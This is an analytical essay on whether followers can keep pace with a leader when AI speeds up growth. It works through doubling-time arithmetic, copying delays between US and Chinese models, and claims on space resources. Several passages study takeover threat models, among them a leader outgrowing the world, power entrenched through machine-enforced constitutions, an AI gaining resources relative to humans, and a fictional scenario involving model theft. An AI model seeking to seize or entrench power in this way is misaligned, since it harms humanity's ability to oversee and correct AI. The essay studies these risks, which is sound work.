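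More expensive credit raises the cost disadvantage in the delay formula. If the disadvantage doubled once, from tenfold to twentyfold, the delay would grow from ten years to 13, and the late adopter would end up with an eighth of the prompt adopter's income instead of a fifth. The late adopter would then keep pace again. In a poverty trap, however, poverty would keep raising the cost of machines, so the delay would keep growing. The formula also holds labour costs constant while incomes multiply. If wages rose first in the leading countries, machines would pay for themselves sooner there, and followers would fall further behind.

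### If AI itself shortens the delay

AI could also make copying easier. A Nigerian company that can't run a chemical plant because it lacks chemical engineers might get the expertise from an AI system. IANS quotes Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, as saying that AI is spreading faster than electricity and the internet did. Coefficient Giving calls the Nigerian example a reason for hope, but doubts that lower technical barriers can outweigh the four causes of delay. That doubt is plausible for the physical causes, since a company with good advice still needs electricity and the money to buy robots.

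Looser regulation might also help poor countries if rich ones restricted AI heavily. Coefficient Giving doubts that rich countries will do so, because the United States, China and Europe are competing. Even if rich democracies did restrict AI, the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

The technical note gives a stronger argument for shorter delays than either of these. If machine costs fall faster, the transition and the delay both shrink in proportion. With costs halving every 18 months instead of every three years, the transition would take seven and a half years and the delay would be five. The prompt adopter would end up 2.2 times as rich as the late one, instead of 4.95 times. If costs took six years to halve, the delay would be 20 years and the prompt adopter would end up 24.5 times as rich.

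Slow progress is worse for followers in this model because final growth is 18% however long the transition takes. The note's sensitivity figures obscure this because they change one assumption at a time. They combine a five-year transition with an unchanged ten-year delay, which makes a fast transition look especially harmful to poor countries. Latham-Proença admits that this combination is "internally strained". If the transition took five years because costs fell three times as fast, the delay would be 3.3 years and the ratio only 1.7. But the transition could also be fast because most tasks are about equally hard to automate, and then the delay would stay at ten years.

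All of this assumes that a country can get machines as soon as they are worth buying. The historical delays behind the ten-year figure come from technologies such as tractors and telephones, which offered ordinary returns. Latham-Proença expects much larger returns to speed up adoption where weak incentives held it back. Larger returns may do little where power, skills or foreign currency are scarce, or where manufacturers sell their limited supply of machines to high-wage countries first.

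## Whether copying gets faster when growth does

In an economy that doubles every 25 years, a follower one year behind the leader is 2.7% below the leader's level. If growth becomes 100 times faster, the economy doubles every three months. If copying also becomes 100 times faster, the delay falls to under four days and the gap is still 2.7%. If the delay stays at one year, the follower is four doublings behind, and the gap is 94%. As growth speeds up further, the gap stays at 2.7% if copying speeds up equally, but approaches 100% if the delay remains one year.

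If growth speeds up by a factor *S* and copying by a factor *C*, the delay in doublings is multiplied by *S*/*C*. The views in the earlier sections differ largely because they assume different values of this ratio. In Latham-Proença's model, the ratio can be exactly 1, because a faster fall in machine costs shortens the leader's transition and the follower's delay equally. This result may not apply to a rival that has to work out how something was made, because the follower in the model only waits until the machines are worth buying.

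Copying usually has several steps, and if one stays slow while growth speeds up, it can eventually undo the benefit of speeding up the others. Suppose nine tenths of the one-year delay becomes 100 times shorter and the other tenth, about five weeks, doesn't change. The delay is then 40 days, or 0.44 doublings, and the follower lacks 26%. If growth and the steps that can speed up become 1,000 times faster instead, the delay falls only to 37 days, but the economy doubles every nine days, so the follower is again four doublings behind.

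A slow step in copying increases the delay, measured in doubling times, only if the leader can skip that step. If both sides have to wait months for a power station, the wait also slows the leader's growth and lengthens the doubling time. But only the copier has to work out how the product was made, because the leader already knows.

### Reverse engineering at human speed

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about this step in 2025, in the comments on Davidson's essay about whether one country could outgrow the world. Kokotajlo argued that technology spreads at the speed at which people work. If China's economy were advancing 100 times faster than normal, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart, understand and copy a new Chinese product. By then the product would probably be obsolete, so he wrote that the spread of technology "might as well not be happening".

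He also expected leaks to become rarer, since AI systems would hold the important secrets and would be easier to keep quiet than a whole industry of people. Davidson agreed about leaks but thought most technology spreads because companies sell and publish things.

Davidson's main objection was that copying is a kind of design work. An imitator starts with clues the inventor didn't have, such as a product to dismantle or a public demonstration of what it can do. If AI makes it 100 times faster to design something from scratch, Davidson argued, it should speed up designing from clues by at least as much.

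After a few messages, Davidson and Kokotajlo noticed that they were picturing different followers. Davidson was imagining that both leader and followers had highly capable AI, while Kokotajlo was imagining a superintelligent leader and human followers. Kokotajlo then accepted that technology might spread almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil had their own superintelligent workforces, but he didn't expect them to have these in time.

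The table shows how much it matters whether copying gets faster when growth does. It assumes that the leader's economy doubles every three months and that people without AI would need a year to copy each new product.

| AI speeds up copying by | Time to copy | Leader's doublings in that time | Follower keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 year | 4 | 6% |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 0.4 | 76% |
| 50 times | 1 week | 0.08 | 95% |
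| 100 times | 4 days | 0.04 | 97% |

Even if a follower's AI is only a tenth as good as the leader's at speeding up this work, the follower keeps three quarters of the leader's level. Kokotajlo seems to underrate this possibility when he suggested that even a follower able to reverse-engineer a product in a month or two would end up with something obsolete. At three-month doublings, a one-month delay leaves the follower with 79% of the leader's level, and a two-month delay leaves it with 63%. An obsolete product can still be worth most of what the newest one is worth, unless the leader uses its advantage to shut the follower out.

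The table leaves out another of Kokotajlo's arguments, that people would never understand many technologies designed by superintelligences and would be unable to manufacture many others even if they understood them. The delay for those technologies would last indefinitely unless the follower got much better AI, so the quality of the follower's AI matters even more.

### Where the two of them still differ

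By the end of the exchange they had narrowed their disagreement to a few questions about the leader's AI and its factories, including how far behind the follower's AI would be. Kokotajlo used the *AI 2027* scenario as a rough guide. In that scenario, when AI has made the leader's algorithmic progress 100 times faster, a project six months behind has not yet reached the level of the best human researchers. The follower's research speeds up later, but Kokotajlo estimated by eye that the leader's would stay about 100 times faster than the follower's. On those numbers, a follower six months behind remains near the top row of the table, even if it works quickly by today's standards.

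Davidson accepted much of this. He wrote that an advantage of that size would be far bigger than any the United States has had over China in the last 70 years, so German companies might well be unable to catch up using Chinese AI. But he expected rapid improvement in software to end at some point, after which Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and machines still had many years of fast growth ahead, Germany could use that AI to copy what it had missed. Kokotajlo agreed that followers might then nearly catch up, but he thought growth in software and growth in physical production would overlap.

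The follower might also be able to rent the leader's AI, which would make the quality of its own matter much less. Davidson described three arrangements. If two American projects were about equally advanced, competition could lead them to sell German firms AI for almost any purpose, including copying American products. A single project that developed all the new technology itself would have good reason to refuse. A single project that only sold its AI to other companies, which owned the inventions, would lose nothing by selling the same AI to German copiers, so the American government would have to step in to prevent it. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best, which might still let followers copy quite fast.

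That leaves the growth of physical capital. Both thought that a leader could outgrow everyone else if it gained more than half of the world's physical capital, valued by its usefulness for further growth, before its rivals had comparable AI. If the leader has six months before then, and the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow, a country that starts with a quarter of the total has to triple its capital to reach half. That takes 1.6 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. If its capital doubled only once a year, its share would reach just 32%. A country that starts with half a percent would need 7.6 doublings, or one every 24 days.

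This is why the two kept returning to whether capital could double in under three months so soon after the explosion in software. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligences could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Kokotajlo had first claimed that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the world from a six-month lead. He later conceded that the Israeli case fails if the United States has more than ten times Israel's computing power, because the Americans would then catch up quickly.

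Davidson also returned to the case of a single company, and thought it probably would not overtake the rest of the world even in the most plausible version. In that version, the company has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number every month by the end of the software explosion and faster after that. It would need 10.6 doublings in six months, or one every 17 days on average, to overtake the world's $400 trillion.

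### Two centuries of adoption delays

There is some historical evidence on whether delays shrink. Comin and Mestieri estimated delays for 25 technologies, counting from the year of invention, and Latham-Proença used their estimates to set a ten-year delay for poor countries. On average, a technology took 42 years to reach a country, but personal computers and mobile phones took 14 years and the internet took six. The internet reached countries near the fast end of the range after three years and those near the slow end after nine.

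Arrival delays have clearly fallen a great deal, but faster growth can't be the main reason. The leading economies now grow by about 2% a year, and they already grew at more than a seventh of that rate in the age of the railway. Cheaper products and better communications are likelier explanations. The record shows that delays can shrink without growth accelerating. It doesn't show whether an acceleration would shrink them, because no economy has ever accelerated as much as Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed. The estimates are also uncertain, since Comin and Mestieri had to infer the delays from the shape of each technology's later spread.

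Comin and Mestieri also find that once a technology has arrived, non-Western countries use it on average only 47% as intensively as Western ones. Countries near the top of the range use it about eight times as intensively as those near the bottom. These gaps widened over the same two centuries in which the arrival delays narrowed, especially for recent technologies. They attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to these gaps.

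Six years is only about 0.17 doublings of an economy that grows by 2% a year, while a country that uses a technology half as much as another is one doubling behind, and a country that uses it an eighth as much is three behind. Intensity of use isn't the same as output, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a country can evidently get a technology quickly and still fall far behind in using it.

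AI could easily follow the same pattern. People in most countries can use a new chatbot within days of its release, so the arrival delay is close to zero. Yet an International Monetary Fund analysis of data from Windows computers, cited by Latham-Proença, found that language model use already lags substantially in poorer countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI will separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and points out that many measures of investment, performance and adoption double every few months. On a measure that doubles every six months, a country one year behind is at a quarter of the leader's level, even if its people can use the same models.

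### How far behind the followers' AI is now

Kokotajlo and Davidson mostly discussed a six-month lead, which is close to the gap between American and Chinese AI models. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that topped the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

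The gap also varied considerably in 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outperformed several leading American models and trailed only the two newest, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). These accounts may be less contradictory than they sound, because new models come out every few months, and the gap widens when the leader releases one and narrows when the follower does.

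The measured delay depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of month. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern in open-weight models, which anyone can download. They were four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

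Delays measured on private tests are longer, probably largely because developers can practise for public ones. A follower can apparently match the leader's published scores before it matches the leader's general ability, so the private-test delays are a better guide to what a follower can do.

According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. If progress would otherwise have continued at about 6 points a year, it became 2.3 times faster. If copying delays shrank in proportion, a seven-month delay would now be three months.

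The measurements do not clearly show that copying gets faster when growth does. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models three months behind the best models overall. In May, it reported that they had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. CAISI's trend lines show an American lead over China of roughly eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

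Hacking ability is the main exception. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks and found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four and five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. The delay shortened even though the leading models were improving rapidly, as Davidson's argument predicts. But these results cover only one field over about a year. The whole record covers an acceleration of perhaps two or three times, so it would be unwise to conclude from it that copying would, or would not, speed up under an acceleration of 100 times.

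Current delays also depend on what followers can get from the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute the abilities of Chinese models partly to China's own computing power, talent and data, and partly to American sources, including smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and help from American models. They think it is better to ask how the gap would change if American companies deliberately slowed down than to ask how large it is today.

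If the leaders speed up, a follower that trains on their output gets better training material, so the part of its progress that comes from copying speeds up automatically. Its own research speeds up only if its own AI is good enough to do the work. A seven-month delay while American companies sell their models to almost anyone is therefore a poor guide to the delay if they stopped selling, which could be much longer.

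### Six months on different yardsticks

The loss from a delay in months depends on what one measures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models at about 3%, the smallest on record, but percentages of a test score can mislead. The open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison trailed by 8 points, or about 5% of the leaders' scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by 8 points. At the average pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months, while Epoch AI estimates the delay at four months. Because the frontier advances in jumps, the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time.

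Doublings seem a more natural unit for a quantity that grows exponentially. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the figures Latham-Proença cites, or every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The table uses these and other doubling times to convert the same six-month delay into doublings.

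| What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings in six months | What a follower six months late has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, in an explosion as fast as *AI 2027* | 9 days | 20 | A millionth |
| Output, at 100 times a 25-year doubling pace | 3 months | 2 | 25% |
| Length of AI's software tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 | 38% |
| Length of AI's software tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 0.9 | 52% |
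| Physical output, in Davidson's estimate for the period soon after AI can do all human work | 1 year | 0.5 | 71% |
| Output, at about today's pace | 25 years | 0.02 | 98.6% |

A Chinese company six months behind today has therefore lost 62% by METR's measure and 1.4% by the economic one, but neither figure is its loss of influence.

The length of a task is a poor measure of its value. A customer with an hour-long task gains little from an AI system that can handle eight-hour tasks. But a small difference in ability might decide the outcome if, for instance, only the better system can find a flaw in a rival's software. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its estimates change with the choice of tasks. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the measure is least dependable for the most capable systems.

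Output has the opposite weakness. It includes everything people buy, most of which has little to do with AI, so an important lead may not show up in it for years. Output can also overstate how much power a lead gives. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reminded Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Those leads are about four and ten doublings, but the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons.

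One way to connect the two yardsticks is to assume that influence rises as some power of the length of task that AI can complete. If the exponent is 1, so that twice the length means twice the influence, a six-month delay reduces a follower's influence by 62%. If it is 0.1, the reduction is 9%. Matching the economic figure of 1.4% would require an exponent of about 0.014. Nobody has measured the exponent, but it must have been very low so far, since the tasks AI can complete have become many times longer since 2023 while economic growth has hardly changed. It would presumably rise as AI took over more of the work that produces wealth and weapons, and a six-month delay would then reduce a follower's influence far more than it does now, even if copying had become no slower.

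## Whether a lost share comes back

A country that copies late can regain the share it lost. It follows the leader's growth path with a delay, so when the leader's growth slows, the late country is still in its fastest years and catches up. The loss can outlast the period of fast growth if the leader uses its temporary advantage to take something the late country can't get back, such as a limited resource or the power to make rules.

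### When growth slows down again

By the general rule, the log gap caused by a delay of *L* years equals the leader's extra growth over the last *L* years. Once the leader has gone *L* years without extra growth, that total is zero and the gap returns to its starting value. Latham-Proença proves this for a temporary boost of any size, provided the follower eventually receives all of it.

Suppose two countries have equal output and both grow by 2% a year. The leader's growth then rises in a straight line to 18% over 15 years, stays there for 15 years, and falls back to 2% over another 15. The follower's growth does the same ten years later.

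| Year | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Leader's output ÷ follower's | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 15 | 18% | 7.3% | 2.9 | 26% |
| 25 | 18% | 18% | 4.95 | 17% |
| 30 | 18% | 18% | 4.95 | 17% |
| 40 | 7.3% | 18% | 2.9 | 26% |
| 45 | 2% | 12.7% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 55 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 50% |

In year 40 the follower grows almost 11 percentage points faster than the leader, although it is only doing what the leader did in year 30. By year 55 both countries produce about 120 times what they would have produced without the boost, and their shares are equal again.

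The recovery is slow, with the leader producing more than twice the follower's output for 32 years. Coefficient Giving points out that even if the gap later closes, billions of people will have been poorer than necessary in the meantime. In a contest over influence, the leader could also use those 32 years to make its advantage permanent.

For the follower to recover fully, growth must also fall all the way back to 2%. If it settled at 6%, the leader would stay 1.5 times as rich as the follower. The larger danger is that the follower's growth never rises as much as the leader's. If it rose only half as much, the leader would end up 11 times as rich, and a later slowdown would not narrow the gap.

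### Four ways the story could continue

Latham-Proença's calculator stops in year 25, when the prompt adopter's income reaches 4.95 times the late adopter's. The technical note and the accompanying post describe four versions of what could happen next.

In the *plateau*, growth stays at 18% everywhere and the ratio stays at 4.95. A rival that began with half the total and copied everything perfectly but ten years late would stay at 17% of the total for as long as the plateau lasted.

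The *fade* is the case in the table, where growth comes back down and the gap disappears.

In the *singularity*, growth keeps accelerating and the gap keeps widening. When the boost has averaged 32 percentage points over the past ten years, the leader is 24.5 times as rich as it would be with the same delay, and when it has averaged 64 points, about 600 times as rich. Coefficient Giving finds this case too hard to analyse. Whoever is ahead might write the rules for everyone afterwards, or there might be so much wealth that early differences stopped mattering. Abundance would settle the question of living standards but leave open who decides what happens to things that exist only once.

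In *convergence*, the follower outgrows the leader even while the leader is still growing fast. A fivefold gap would close in 80 years if the follower grew 2 percentage points faster than the leader, and in 32 years if it grew 5 points faster. Coefficient Giving thinks convergence would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, whereas the gains from AI during the transition come mostly from machines, which have owners and prices. The post recommends aiming for convergence without counting on it.

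In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson remarks that even a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. A follower six months behind would reach the limit only six months after the leader. But Davidson also thinks the economy might double every few weeks near the limit. If it doubled weekly, six months would contain 26 doublings, and the leader would briefly be tens of millions of times larger than the follower.

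The follower catches up with the leader only in technology. Once every party has the best possible technology, each one's output depends on how much land, energy and material it controls. The follower regains its old share only if these are still divided as they were before.

### Countries that started late

Economic history gives some reason to hope that shares can recover even without a slowdown. In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, Lucas (2000) simulates the spread of industrialisation across the world and uses the result to forecast inequality over the following hundred years. He compares the process to a horse race in which the starting gates open at different times, a metaphor that Conversable Economist's *Global Equality and the Lucas Horse Race* (2011) recommends for understanding the last two centuries. The countries have equal populations and, until 1800, equal and unchanging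 incomes. Then one country begins to grow, and the others join it later. A late starter grows faster the further behind it is, because it can use what the leaders have already learned.

In a simple example with five countries, one starts growing in 1800 at 2% a year, and another starts every 50 years after that. Each late starter grows by 2% a year plus 2.5 percentage points for every unit of its log gap with the leader. A country that starts when the leader is 7.4 times as rich has a log gap of 2, so it grows by 7% a year at first and slows down as it catches up.

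| Year | Leader's income ÷ poorest country's | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1 | 20% |
| 1850 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 1900 | 7.4 | 46% |
| 1950 | 20 | 39% |
| 2000 | 55 | 31% |
| 2050 | 3.1 | 25% |
| 2100 | 1.4 | 22% |

Inequality rises while most countries have yet to start growing and falls once most have started. The leader's share peaks a century before the gap between the richest and poorest countries does, because by then several others are catching up. The leader grows at 2% throughout. If the late starters had repeated the leader's history with a delay and grown no faster than it did, the leader's share would have settled at 64%. Lucas's model is therefore a case of convergence, and its result depends on copying being faster than inventing.

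The evidence that income gaps between countries open is stronger than the evidence that they close again. Lucas (2004) estimates in *The Industrial Revolution* that people in the English-speaking countries were about twice as rich as those in the poor countries of Africa and Asia in 1850, and perhaps six times as rich in 1900. By 1990 the United States was 18 times as rich as the poorest countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore rose from among the poorest countries to at least a third of the American income level within a few decades, but overall inequality between countries was about the same in 1990 as in 1960.

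Lucas expected the remaining countries to join in one after another. More recent World Bank figures, cited by Latham-Proença, are mixed. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person grew by 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States, but shrank by 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.2% in Nigeria. Lucas blamed such failures on socialist planning, corruption and lawlessness, and observed that no country had succeeded by trying to make everything itself. Producers in poor countries learn by competing with those in rich ones, so a leader that refused to trade could stop them from learning this way.

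Full automation might end catch-up growth even if trade continued. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that poor countries have grown faster than rich ones over the past 75 years because they had many workers whose labour they used inefficiently, and imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. If machines could do all the work, spare workers would no longer be an advantage, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, such as the Gulf states, but resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

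That would make Lucas's convergence level off, at least for countries short of capital. A follower that has plenty of machines but lacks the leader's designs is in a better position, since designs can still spread. So the catch-up of the twentieth century is more encouraging for a rich rival a few months behind in AI than for a capital-poor country such as Malawi.

### Claims on what nobody owns yet

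Davidson argues that even if the follower eventually recovers all of the leader's technology, the leader could keep its advantage by claiming unowned resources while it is ahead. These include the high seas and patents, but solar energy is by far the largest. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that collected all of the Sun's energy could produce about a billion times as much, unless it ran short of materials first.

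Suppose two parties start out equal, but one copies late. Its share has fallen from 50% to 20% when it becomes possible to collect the Sun's energy in space. The two divide this energy in proportion to their current strength, so the late party gets 20%. Some years later, it has copied everything and again produces half of the Earth's output. But the Earth's output is now only a billionth of the total, so the late party's overall share is still 20%. If the two had divided the Sun's energy before the acceleration began, or after the late party had caught up, each would have half.

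The damage depends on how large the new resources are compared with the old ones. The follower's share would recover to 35% if the new resources only doubled the total, but to 23% if they multiplied it by ten. The damage also depends on when the new resources are divided. In the 55-year example above, the follower's share is at or below 20% for about 17 years, from year 19 to year 36. A division in that period would make the worst of its temporary loss permanent, even if nobody attacked anyone or took more than a proportionate share.

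A leader might also take more than its share. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize over 90% of the solar system. Other countries would see the danger and have good reason to resist, although the leader might win them over by binding itself to respect their sovereignty. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives reasons to expect a large first-mover advantage in building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Collectors power the mines and factories that make more collectors. On the post's figures, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years, so a four-year delay is 6.3 doublings. If the first party began with $500 million, a rival that started four years later would need to begin with $40 billion to draw level.

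A delay in filling a limited space can't be reversed the way a delay in learning a technique can, because when the leader runs out of room and slows down, the follower has no room left either. The post adds that the party with collectors closest to the Sun could shade everyone else's.

Its numbers are rough, and the construction times rest mainly on an unpublished model. One commenter replies that anyone with the necessary machines would already be racing to expand and wouldn't wait a year, let alone four. Davidson, also in the comments, suspects that Earth has so much room for growth that the leader would have won before space mattered. If so, claims in space would confirm the leader's existing dominance, but they would still remove the follower's chance of recovering when technology reached its limits.

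### Force, and rules that last

Military conquest is an older way to make an advantage permanent. People disagree more about how large a lead conquest requires than about whether the lead has to be used. Kokotajlo accepts that a country far ahead of everyone else would at some point have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory, on Earth or in space, or the rest of the world would eventually catch up.

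A leader could also write rules that last longer than its advantage. In the past, such rules tended to decay because rulers died and their successors wanted other things. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AI could change this. The leading power would train an AI system to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, and would make every military and police machine obey that constitution. It would keep copies of the original system in several places, and as later versions learned and changed, it could load the original to check whether they still had the same goals. This method requires far more reliable control over an AI's goals than developers have today, and a leader that tried it too early might entrench something it didn't intend.

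The leader wouldn't need permanent control at first. In the essay's example, a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40. If each period is twice as long as the last and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has a 60% chance of lasting through ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years. If it had to renew its power every ten years, with the same chance of success each time, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. This depends on each period of control making a longer one possible. Surveillance and obedient armies make that plausible, but no government has yet done it.

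The limits of technology let followers catch up, as Davidson says, but Forethought expects them also to end the upheavals that new inventions used to cause for people in power. A follower could then match all of the leader's technology and still be unable to change how the world is divided. This would be especially likely in space if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever held one could keep it indefinitely. The systems would go to whoever was strongest when settlement began if they were allocated by "finders keepers", or to whoever was richest if they were auctioned. A procedure that everyone had agreed on might be fairer, but it could also contain mistakes that nobody could later correct.

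### Unequal saving

A temporary gap could also last because one side reinvests more than the other. Such gaps used to partly correct themselves, because extra machines were of limited use without extra workers. Full automation would remove that limit.

With Korinek and Suh's figures for a fully automated economy, a country that invests 56% of its output grows by 18% a year, and one that invests 50% grows by 15%. This difference would halve the second country's relative position every 23 years. After 53 years, it would have lost as much as it would from a ten-year delay on the plateau, and its relative position would still be declining.

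By the same arithmetic, if the late country were the one that invested 56%, it would make up a 4.95-fold gap in those 53 years. Trammell doubts that the poorer side will usually save more, since rich people tend to save a larger part of their income and earn higher returns on it. Some of the best investments are open only to large investors, and privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. But this evidence is about households, so it is only weak evidence about whether a leading country or company would outsave its closest rival.

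### Protecting a share in advance

The most direct protection is to agree on a division before anyone is ahead. In the Sun's energy example, a binding agreement to divide the energy equally would raise the late party's final share from 20% to 50%. Both sides have reason to sign while neither knows who will lead. Once one side is four times as strong, it has little reason to sign and a strong reason to break an earlier agreement.

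The parties could also agree to wait. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale resource extraction and space settlement to keep options open. Waiting suits a pure delay in copying, because the loss shrinks by itself. In the 55-year example, a ban on claims would restore the follower to 37% if it held until year 45, and to 50% if it held until year 55. But it would do nothing for a follower on a plateau. The leader would also have to honour the ban during the years when it had the most to gain by breaking it.

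AI might make such promises easier to keep. Forethought's idea of a machine-enforced constitution also applies to treaties, if both sides build their military and police machines to obey them and can inspect each other's machines. Current law is closer to first come, first served. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says that both American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, allow companies to mine asteroids.

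A follower could instead own part of the leader. Suppose the two equal parties exchange a quarter of their assets before the acceleration, when the exchange costs neither of them anything. If one then falls behind by a factor of 4.95, it owns three quarters of its own assets and a quarter of the leader's, or 33% of the total instead of 17%. If they exchange half of their assets, each ends up with 50% whoever leads.

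The companies that matter most are hard to buy into. Trammell observes that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in a private AI company such as xAI, while an ordinary American retirement account can't. Ordinary savers can own a little of such companies indirectly, through shares in public firms that have invested in them. Trammell also mentions Bostrom's proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few huge publicly traded companies, or even one, regulated like utilities. This would make wide ownership much easier to arrange, though a single company would also be more tempting to seize. Foreign shareholders also depend on the leader's courts, so they are least protected when the leader has decided to keep everything.

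Taxation, which Davidson suggested for American factories in Germany, doesn't require a follower to have bought anything. Suppose the leader produces 4.95 times as much as the follower, half of the leader's output comes from factories on the follower's soil, and the follower takes 30% of that half in tax. The follower's share of total output then rises from 17% to 29%.

But investors can respond to a tax by building factories elsewhere, and capital shifts faster when growth is fast. Trammell considers an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves existing capital in place but puts all new investment into the other country. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 18% this would take a little over two years, and at 100% less than one. Machines that need no workers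 could also operate where no government has the right to tax them, including international waters and space. Countries could prevent this by setting a common tax, but a country that stayed out might attract so much capital that it outgrew those trying to punish it.

Kokotajlo agreed that other countries would receive a lot of money if the leader let them tax its companies, but he questioned how much of the wider universe that money could buy. This more basic doubt applies to dividends as much as to taxes. Davidson answered that the money could buy advanced AI and new physical technology, which would give those countries the means to settle space. Kokotajlo replied that the leader would refuse to sell such technology to anyone who might use it to compete for the stars.

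As with renting the leader's AI to copy its products, the answer depends on how many sellers there are. If there is only one, its customers can be rich and still have no way to expand. They would have to copy the technology themselves first, and by then the leader might have claimed whatever was worth having.

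## How much delay the strategy-stealing assumption can tolerate

Christiano considers the strategy-stealing assumption a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true, and lists ways it could fail. While the leader is growing, a late copy gains less than the original, so the approximation gets worse as the delay gets longer. Christiano doesn't give a maximum tolerable delay. The limits below are derived from the formula for a follower's loss and are not his.

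### The longest tolerable delay

A follower that is *n* doublings behind keeps 2^(−*n*) of the leader's level. If it is willing to lose at most a fraction *x*, then 2^(−*n*) must be at least 1 − *x*. Since *n* = *L*/*d*, this means

*L* ≤ *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *x*))

For a loss of 10%, the logarithm is 0.152, so the follower can be late by about 15% of a doubling time.

| Doubling time | To lose at most 1% | At most 10% | At most 25% | At most 50% |
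|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 4 months | 3.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 5 years | 26 days | 9 months | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 5 days | 55 days | 5 months | 1 year |
| 6 months | 2.6 days | 4 weeks | 2.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 13 days | 1 month |

At roughly today's growth rate, a country can take almost four years to copy something and stay within the 10% limit. If the economy doubles every month, the country has less than five days, and many organisations take longer than that to approve a purchase.

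The same formula gives the shortest doubling time at which a given delay is tolerable. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a fictional scenario that links to Christiano's post, begins with two American AI companies one month behind the leader and a Chinese company more than six months behind. If those delays applied to everything the companies did, the American companies would stay within the 10% limit as long as the doubling time was at least 6.6 months. The Chinese company would need a doubling time of more than three years. In the story, it catches up much sooner by stealing the leader's model.

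These limits assume that growth is steady and that the follower lags by the same amount of time in everything. If the two sides start equal and the leader switches from doubling every 25 years to doubling every year, the 10% limit rises from 55 days to 58 because the follower also grows while it copies. If the leader is still accelerating, the limit is shorter because later doublings take less time.

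Under hyperbolic growth, any fixed delay eventually exceeds the limit. When a leader has time *R* left before the date at which its output would become infinite, a follower that is *L* late has *R*/(*R* + *L*) of the leader's output, so it has lost more than 10% once *R* is less than nine times *L*. A follower that is a year late exceeds the limit nine years before that date, and one that is a day late exceeds it nine days before. To stay within the limit, a follower would have to keep shortening its delay so that it never exceeded a ninth of the time left.

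Actual growth would stop accelerating at some point, and the shortest doubling time it reached would limit how late followers could be. If that doubling time was 18 days, they could be at most 2.7 days late.

### What a large majority can absorb

The 10% limit is much stricter than a large majority needs just to remain a majority. In Christiano's example, people start with 99% of the world's resources. If their resources fall by 10% relative to the AI's, they still have 98.9% of the total.

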